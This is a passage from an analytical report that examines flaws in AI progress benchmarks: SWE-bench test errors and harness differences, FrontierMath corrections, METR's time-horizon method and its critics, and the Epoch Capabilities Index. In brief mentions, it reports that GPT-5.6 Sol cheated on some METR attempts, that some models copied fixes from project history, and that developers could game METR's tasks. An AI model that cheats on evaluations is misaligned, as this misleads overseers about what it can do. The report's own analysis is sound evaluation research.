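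The SWE-bench Pro trend also has a harness problem. OpenAI writes that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a rise of 57 points. Scale's launch score for GPT-5 was 23.3%, but its leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Measured from 41.8%, the rise would be 38.5 points. Scale has also run some models with a limit of 50 turns and others with a limit of 250.

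### Errors in FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's unpublished problems for the benchmark, yet many had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

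backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. This is what a shared error tends to do. It lowers everyone's score, so a comparison between models gives little sign that anything is wrong. OpenAI and Epoch had disagreed about o3's score on FrontierMath, but both had used uncorrected problems.

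### Ten evaluators, one error

Epoch and Vals AI report similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's run and 69.8% in Vals AI's, and GPT-5.2 scored 74% and 75.8%. The benchmark's maintainers also ran it on current models in February 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed their results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they did not come from the AI companies. Separate runs are a good check on developers' harnesses and on mistakes in any one evaluator's set-up, but they cannot show whether the tests are right because they all use the same ones.

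Suppose the tests for 10% of problems reject every correct patch, and a model can solve 90% of the other problems. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If ten evaluators each run the benchmark with an independent random error of 1 point, their average has a standard error of about 0.3 points. They would report 81% with a 95% interval from 80.4% to 81.6%, although the model's true ability is 90%.

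### Opposite errors near the ceiling

Tests that reject correct patches lower a score, while contamination raises it. Let f be the share of problems with such tests and a the share of fair problems that a model can solve. With no memory of the answers, it scores

B = (1 − f)a.

If it remembers enough to pass a share c of the problems it would otherwise fail, its score becomes

B + c(1 − B).

The table uses invented values, with f fixed at 10% and memory growing as more copies of the solutions get into training data.

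| Year | True ability (a) | Share recovered by memory (c) | Score, faulty tests only | Score, faulty tests and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 85.5% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 88.2% | 95.3% |

With faulty tests alone, scores cannot pass 90%. The trend flattens below that level, and a forecaster who expects a maximum of 100% may conclude that the models have reached the limit of their ability. Adding memory hides this ceiling. In the last year, true ability rises by 3 points, but the measured score rises by 5.4. The final score is 2.7 points below true ability, compared with 8 points in year 1, so the level is more accurate just when the growth rate is most exaggerated.

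Lenient tests also raise scores, but they affect the trend differently. If they accept a fixed share of wrong patches, they raise weak models' scores most, because weak models submit more wrong patches. Measured growth is then slower than actual growth.

Vals AI's scores under mini-SWE-agent rose from 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.0% for Opus 5. The scores alone don't show how much of that rise came from memorization rather than greater skill.

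### New problems and new ways of marking

Grading the same work differently can provide independent evidence. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the 12 projects review 296 AI-written patches and some of the original human fixes. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

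The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Some rejected patches were badly written, and others did not fix the bug or broke other code. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of meeting the standard.

METR's evidence on the trend is weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

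METR's result also conflicts with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 19%, still far below OpenAI's 59.4%. The samples differ, since OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 struggled with. The standards also differ, because OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject a patch that works, whereas a maintainer may reject a working patch because it is untidy.

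Only the marking in METR's study is independent. METR took the patches from Epoch's earlier runs, so if Epoch's old harness made a model perform worse, both of METR's scores for that model would be too low.

New problems protect against contamination, but they make scores harder to compare over time. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* describes a benchmark that used 57 new GitHub tasks for its February 2026 results, where the top score was 65.3%. A score near 65% on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. An unchanged model's score could easily move by 9 points between two rounds with different tasks.

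Another option is to test models on private code, as Scale does with 276 tasks from companies' unpublished software. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on these tasks and 23.1% on the public set. The private score could be lower because the public set is contaminated or because the private tasks are harder, and outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks to find out.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test with no answer key to leak. Its 68 mathematical problems were unsolved in August 2026 and are written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A problem's formal statement could still contain a mistake, and once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training.

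Changing the test also breaks the trend series. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the project history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 with Codex went from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8. As with a change of harness, the remedy is to rerun earlier models, as Epoch did for some of them after correcting FrontierMath. This costs money and works only while developers still offer the earlier models.

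## METR's time horizon: one set of measurements behind many forecasts

Benchmark scores are of little use to forecasters once they approach 100%, as happened on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizon has no maximum, so its trend can continue after models have passed every older test. METR also runs the models itself instead of relying on developers' scores. But METR is a single evaluator with one set of tasks, and governments, forecasters and developers all use its results to describe how fast the horizon is growing.

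### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes METR's method. METR pays people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task while it times them. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model, and a program marks the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Each AI model then tries the same task by itself, typically eight times.

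For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 50% where t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow, with a predicted success rate of 37% even on a 30-hour task. With a curve this shallow, small errors in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded 5 percentage points more often on tasks of around 12 hours, its horizon would have been about 40% longer.

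METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method itself does not make the growth exponential.

METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains that the time horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time an AI can work without help. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than a person would.

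### Who measured the published doubling times

METR's first result was a doubling time of about seven months, or 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It published three doubling times from the new results, each for a different period. Other organisations have published their own figures:

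| Doubling time | Publisher | Data used | Type | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR | First suite, models since 2019 | New measurement | 3.4x |
| 196 days | METR | Larger suite, models since 2019 | Partly new measurement | 3.6x |
| 131 days | METR | Same results, models since 2023 | Reanalysis | 6.9x |
| 89 days | METR | Same results, models since 2024 | Reanalysis | 17x |
| 4.2 months | UK AISI | METR's 80% horizons | Reanalysis | 7.2x |
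| 4 to 4.5 months | AI Futures Project | METR's horizons | Reanalysis | 6.3x to 8x |
| "Roughly every four months" | Anthropic | METR's horizons | Citation | 8x |

The last three figures come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A government institute, a forecasting group and an AI company all say that the horizon doubles about every four months, but none of their figures adds a new test of a model, so together they provide about as much evidence as one report. METR's own figures for 2023 onwards and 2024 onwards also overlap, because every model in the shorter period is in the longer one too.

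The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, another reanalysis, estimates recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 110 days, up from about 3x a year before 2024. These figures differ mainly because analysts start their trend lines at different dates.

News reports can omit this detail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. A reader who compared this with the original figure of seven months might conclude that METR had contradicted itself.

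### Forecasts built on the horizon

METR's forecast extended the long-run trend. Kwa writes that it reached tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. The table shows how long it would take to get from Opus 4.6's horizon to that length at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times. The second row uses a lower estimate of that horizon, which METR calculated by leaving out the public tasks and correcting for errors in the human times.

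| Starting horizon | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 h 59 min | 26 months | 11 months |
| 5 h 20 min | 34 months | 15 months |

The choice of doubling time matters more than the choice of starting point, although both doubling times come from METR.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more complicated model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the project called METR's suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The project's model allows later doublings to take less time than earlier ones. Kwa warns that this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. The model therefore uses METR's measurements for AI's current level, but its forecast date depends largely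 on judgement.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Similar dates from the two models would be weak confirmation, because one is derived from the other. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, based on its reanalysis of METR's data.

Other forecasters convert a different measure into hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd started from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters usually convert index scores into time horizons using the relation between the two among models that METR has tested. METR's suite has no tasks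 longer than 30 hours, so Todd's estimate extends beyond the data.

Some forecasting panels ask what METR's longest measured time horizon will be on a given date, and METR's published figure determines the correct answer. A forecaster who answers correctly by extending METR's trend has shown that METR's figures are predictable. If METR's task suite exaggerates growth, the forecast and the published figure will both contain the same error.

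In November 2026 the AI Futures Project and other forecasters updated their timelines in response to a different kind of METR study, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR did the analysis, but the index is Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz asks why the forecasters had needed METR's study before they believed what the companies were already saying.

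Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This is less of a problem for the time horizon, since METR can test a released model without special access. But a forecaster who treats the horizon and the November study as two independent METR measurements should remember that the study relies on Anthropic's data.

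### How one correction spreads

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the software that fitted its curves. The software penalised steep curves, a standard technique called regularisation, but the penalty was strong enough to make all the curves slightly too shallow. The error raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Fixing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

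The mistake made the trend slightly too steep because it lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for late ones. Growth with a doubling time of 89 days produces 8.2 doublings in two years, and a 20% reduction removes 0.32 doublings. If only the last value falls by 20%, the doubling time between the first and last models rises to about 93 days. A line through the corrected values reaches any given threshold about a month later.

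The January doubling times predate the fix, as do any charts or spreadsheets that copied METR's results at the time. The correction could also change the answer to a panel question. For example, a 20% correction would lower a model's measured horizon from 14 hours to 11.2, below a 12-hour threshold.

METR publishes its raw data, so an outsider could have found this mistake by reanalyzing it. Reanalysis probably would not reveal an error in the tasks or in how people were timed.

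### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so solving one more raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The problem predates the newest models. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar work and raise its measured horizon, perhaps without intending to.

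METR's Alexander Barry tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on the analysis. All but one of the horizons below come from the same runs. For the second row, he changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes marked as passed | About 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
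| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, better performance produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% crossing point to a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

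The result for private tasks could mean that Opus 4.6 had been trained on the public ones. Most of the difference came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, METR's published set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks the model is just very good at this kind of problem. Still, METR could not rule out training on the public tasks without relying partly on Anthropic's statement.

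The spread was even larger for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated its horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

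METR has since tried to extend the suite. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But the models did badly at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

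### What the critics dispute

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how METR chose its tasks and timed the people who did them. METR concedes much of this. Kwa writes that METR's designers mostly make tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do in a year or two, which could bias the selection. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear goals, unlike much real work. The people METR timed were skilled professionals, but top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. METR averaged the times using the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would have made the task lengths about 25% longer.

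These objections mostly concern the level of the horizon rather than its growth rate, so Kwa considers the long-run doubling time more reliable than any single model's horizon.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and METR has no successful human attempts for most of its longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the task lengths come from expert estimates instead of timed attempts. Barry found that four fifths of METR's expert estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. He also thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimates. A task can rank among the longest because it is long or because someone overestimated its length.

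Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of 2, and that this doubles the measured horizons of only the newest models. A series with 12 doublings in six years would then have only 11 real ones, so its doubling time should be 6.5 months instead of 6, an increase of 9%. A series with four doublings in 16 months would have only three, so its doubling time should be 5.3 months instead of 4, an increase of a third. The apparent acceleration since 2024 is therefore much less certain than the long-run growth, a concern that METR's Tom Cunningham has also raised.

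The human times could also be wrong in the other direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, METR would have underestimated how long the long tasks take, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

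METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 AI models. They found that difficulty barely rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose roughly steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

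Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, while the strongest models' curves hardly changed. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it to hours, the values followed METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability even where human time is a misleading unit.

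They also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides far less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks, and only new tasks can make up for the shortage of long ones.

### Horizons from other data

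A real replication needs new tasks, new human times and new runs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) has all three. The website Project Euler publishes mathematical problems that usually require some programming, and records how soon after publication each user submits the correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt took 50 problems and defined the human time for each as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times. The AI results came from MathArena, a separate project that runs models on new mathematics problems.

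They fitted the same type of curve as METR. GPT-5.4 had the longest horizon, at 4.3 hours, and the best models' horizons doubled about every 75 days between March 2025 and March 2026. METR's 89-day doubling time covers a longer period and different tasks, so the two figures need not match, but both show very fast growth. This result is better evidence for METR's recent trend than the three reports of "about four months", because an error in METR's tasks, human times or runs could not have affected it.

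The exact figure of 75 days is uncertain because it comes from a line through only seven models, and only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the strongest models' horizons. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.4 hours, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 9.3. These horizons are hard to compare with METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 because the human times come from some of the site's fastest users, who may not have started as soon as a problem appeared. The harness also matters. GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours by itself and 1.44 hours in a system that let it work through a problem in several steps, though Holmes and Schmitt caution that other conditions differed too.

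UK AISI has measured time horizons using its own hacking tasks and runs, but it follows METR's idea of measuring ability by how long tasks take humans. Its newest results were above its earlier trend, which supports METR's finding of rapid recent growth. The 4.2-month doubling time in UK AISI's report describes METR's 80% horizons, not the hacking results.

As in METR's suite, a computer can check most of the answers in these replications. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can easily train models on such work by rewarding correct answers. Separate measurements of these abilities could all be accurate and still overstate how fast AI is improving at other work.

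METR applied its method to several other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of jobs, which found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it.

Naam compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. Horizons converted from index scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. If he is right, METR's suite gives the wrong growth rate for the work that matters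 most to forecasts of automated AI research. But outsiders cannot repeat the developers' measurements.

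## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining scores from mixed sources

Unlike METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many sources, so one faulty benchmark distorts the result less. It also lets analysts compare models over a longer period than most single benchmarks cover. But developers supply some of the scores, and several of the benchmarks overlap with one another or with other trend series.

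### Putting different tests on one scale

A plain average of scores would not work, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adapting a method that schools use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Google DeepMind, itself a developer, funded the paper, and two of its staff co-wrote it, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent Epoch product.

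The current formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, Epoch puts the difficulty of the WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks at 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. The same improvement on ARC-AGI takes only 13 points because its slope is 0.21.

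Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. It does not use release dates or training compute. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, so the scale is arbitrary and Epoch has to set it by fixing the values of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Suppose two models have each taken two of three tests:

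| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 80% | 40% |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a slope of 0.1 for every test and a difficulty of 140 for the middle test. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the score. Model A scored 50% on the middle test, so its capability is also 140. Model B scored 80%, so its capability is 140 + ln(4)/0.1, or 153.9. A's other score then gives a difficulty of 118.0 for the easy test, and B's other score gives 157.9 for the hard test. For the missing scores, the formula predicts about 97% for B on the easy test and 14% for A on the hard one.

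B's lead of 13.9 points depends entirely on the middle test, the only one both models took. If A's developer exaggerated A's score on that test and the true figure was 40%, A's capability should be 135.9. If the developer exaggerated A's score on the easy test instead, A's capability would not change, but the easy test would look easier than it is. In the real index, many models take each test, so one wrong score has a smaller effect but spreads to more values.

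### Where the scores come from

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed 59 benchmarks and published index values for 264 models.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, METR Time Horizons |
| Developer reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag |

Epoch added the developer-reported benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty. Most of them are old and easy. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school mathematics problems. According to the release dates in Ho and colleagues, 13 of the 14 came out between 2016 and 2022, and the other, a hacking test called Cybench, came out in 2024. Of the index's other benchmarks dated in the paper, only ARC-AGI-1 and MATH Level 5 are from 2022 or earlier.

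Dependence on developers is therefore almost certainly greatest for the early models. Evaluators can run a new test on an old model, but the model may fail nearly every question. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing. A weak model from 2023 could hardly meet that requirement without MMLU, GSM8K and similar tests. (This is an inference from the tests' age and difficulty, since Epoch lists sources by benchmark and not by model.)

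Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. It responds that its own runs and the independent leaderboards include bad results as well as good ones. This defence is reasonable for recent models, which have many such scores, but weak for early models.

Exaggerated scores may distort the index less than they distort a single-benchmark series. Suppose developers inflate every MMLU score by the same amount in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The fit then assigns MMLU a lower difficulty and leaves every model's capability unchanged, as with the easy test in the example. For the same reason, the series can switch from developer-reported benchmarks to independently run ones without a jump.

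The harm comes from inflation that differs between models on the same test. Even adding the same number of percentage points to every score has unequal effects, because moving from 90% to 95% counts 3.7 times as much on this scale as moving from 50% to 55%. The best models of 2023 and 2024 scored close to 90% on MMLU, so a few extra points could have raised their index values noticeably. The fit gives scores near the maximum less weight, which reduces the effect.

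### Inputs that overlap

METR's time horizon is one of the 32 leaderboard inputs to the index, so the two are not independent evidence of the same trend. The overlap is small for a model with many scores. A METR result that on its own would place a model 6 points too high would raise its index value by 0.4 points if it were one of 15 equally weighted scores, and by 1.5 points if it were one of four.

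Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons before METR's results entered the index. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is better evidence of agreement than a comparison made afterward, though any two measures that rise steadily over time will match fairly well.

The two series could also share an error without sharing data. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the acceleration both showed in 2024 may be a shared measurement artefact. People design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do, as METR does with its tasks. If test designers everywhere changed their idea of a hard problem at about the same time, the slopes of both series could change together.

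FrontierMath appears four times in the list, as the old and corrected versions of its easier tiers and of its hardest tier. When a model has taken both versions of a tier, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one, so the model's result does not count twice. As a result, no model has scores on both versions in the fit, and Epoch has to infer their relative difficulty from the models' other scores. The easier and hardest tiers still count as separate benchmarks, although OpenAI funded both.

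Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured this effect in a similar method that weights all benchmarks equally. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and listed some benchmarks several times. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut the average shift to 0.63 places. Neither shift is large for a ranking this long, but either could change which model is first.

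Overlap also makes the index look more precise than it is. Epoch's formula allows for random error in each score, but not for an error that several of a model's scores share, such as one caused by a developer's generous harness. If a model has four scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent scores, and the model's interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if the errors were independent.

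### Taking the highest score

Many models have several scores on the same benchmark because evaluators tried different reasoning levels or hosting providers. Epoch AI takes the highest score to measure the upper end of each model's ability. This also protects the model's score from faults at a hosting provider, which usually lower scores.

The rule favours models that evaluators test more often. If someone runs WeirdML at five equally good settings, and each score has a random error of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 3.5 percentage points too high on average. Near a score of 50%, one index point is worth about 2 percentage points on WeirdML, so the highest score overstates the model's capability by 1.7 index points. If all the model's benchmarks overstated its capability by this much, its index value would also be 1.7 points too high, which is about six weeks of progress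 at the recent rate.

Recent leading models probably benefit most. They come with several reasoning levels, while the original GPT-4 had none. Epoch AI's staff also say, in replies to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that they prioritize testing frontier models. Both factors would make the trend slightly too steep. If the excess grew from zero to 1.7 points over three years, it would add about 0.6 points a year to the trend.

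### What a correlation of 0.73 shows

The index assumes that one number can summarise a model's ability. To support this, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Elsewhere on the page, Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the medians for same-category and different-category benchmarks, apparently by mistake.

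If each score is the sum of a part common to all benchmarks and a part specific to one, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the common part's share of the variance. A correlation of 0.73 would then mean that roughly three quarters of the variance is common. This is consistent with a general capability, but other things could also produce a common part.

Release date is one reason that scores on different benchmarks correlate. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch points out that models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Developers' training choices are another reason, since programming and mathematics scores will rise together if all developers work on those skills in the same years. Shared evaluators could also contribute, because Epoch runs several of the benchmarks itself, and a fault in its testing that affects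 one company's models could lower their scores on all of these.

Some pairs of benchmarks also share very few models. Epoch required only five, and two unrelated rankings of five models will correlate at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. Chance cannot explain a median of 0.73 over more than a hundred pairs, but it makes the individual values unreliable. A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of one another, on benchmarks from different evaluators.

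A single number misses some differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for subsets of the benchmarks, and the LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* replaces the single scale with four skills. The index can give a fair summary of overall progress, but its growth rate depends on the mix of tests.

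### The trend and its weaker half

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the later rate may be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

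In September 2026 Epoch AI divided the models differently. It found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models without reasoning training. This analysis uses the same index with newer models, so it extends the earlier finding more than it confirms it.

Ho and colleagues also found that growth nearly doubled in the spring of 2024. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with steady growth, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Epoch's later analysis instead resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times. Two lines fitted the data better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion.

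The growth rate before April 2024 is less reliable than the later rate because it depends more on developers' own scores. If inflation in those scores raised the index by 3 points more at the end of that period than at its start, 2.3 years earlier, the true early rate would be 7.1 points a year, and growth would have sped up by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.9. If inflation raised the index by 3 points less at the end than at the start, the early rate would be 9.6 points a year and the factor would be 1.6. The recent rate of about 15 points a year would hardly change in either case.

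Refitting the index to new data has changed the order of leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 edition but a quarter of a point behind it in the September 2026 edition. Between the same two editions, the value for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, rose by 4.5 points. Forecasters should therefore take all values from the same edition.

Anthropic's internal version of the index is not independent either. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and adds the company's own benchmarks. The web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that growth in this version sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which Claude model marks the change.

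### Leaving benchmarks out

Ho and colleagues tested how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random and refitting the data, 100 times over. On the index's present scale, their main estimate is about 13 points a year, and 95% of the refits gave between 10 and 15. This test would not reveal a bias common to developers' scores, because dropping benchmarks at random leaves roughly the same mix of sources each time.

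They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to certain tests. They compared ten benchmarks that no major developer had reported with nine that at least one had. Models came out 0.12 of the paper's units higher on the reported ones, which is nearly 3 index points, or about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Of the 14 benchmarks for which the index now relies on developers, only Cybench is that recent, so the test provides almost no evidence about the early part of the trend.

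Epoch AI also analyzed one of the index's inputs, WeirdML, on its own and found that a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models. The test also gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for.

Neither the paper nor Epoch's documentation reports a fit without the 14 developer-reported benchmarks, or one that removes each benchmark in turn. Outsiders could run both, since Epoch has published its code and Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers the scores for download. An analyst would fit the index with and without the 14 benchmarks and compare the growth rates before and after April 2024. Both fits should cover the same models, because losing weak models could by itself change the early rate.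 Repeatedly removing 14 other benchmarks at random would show how large a change to expect by chance.

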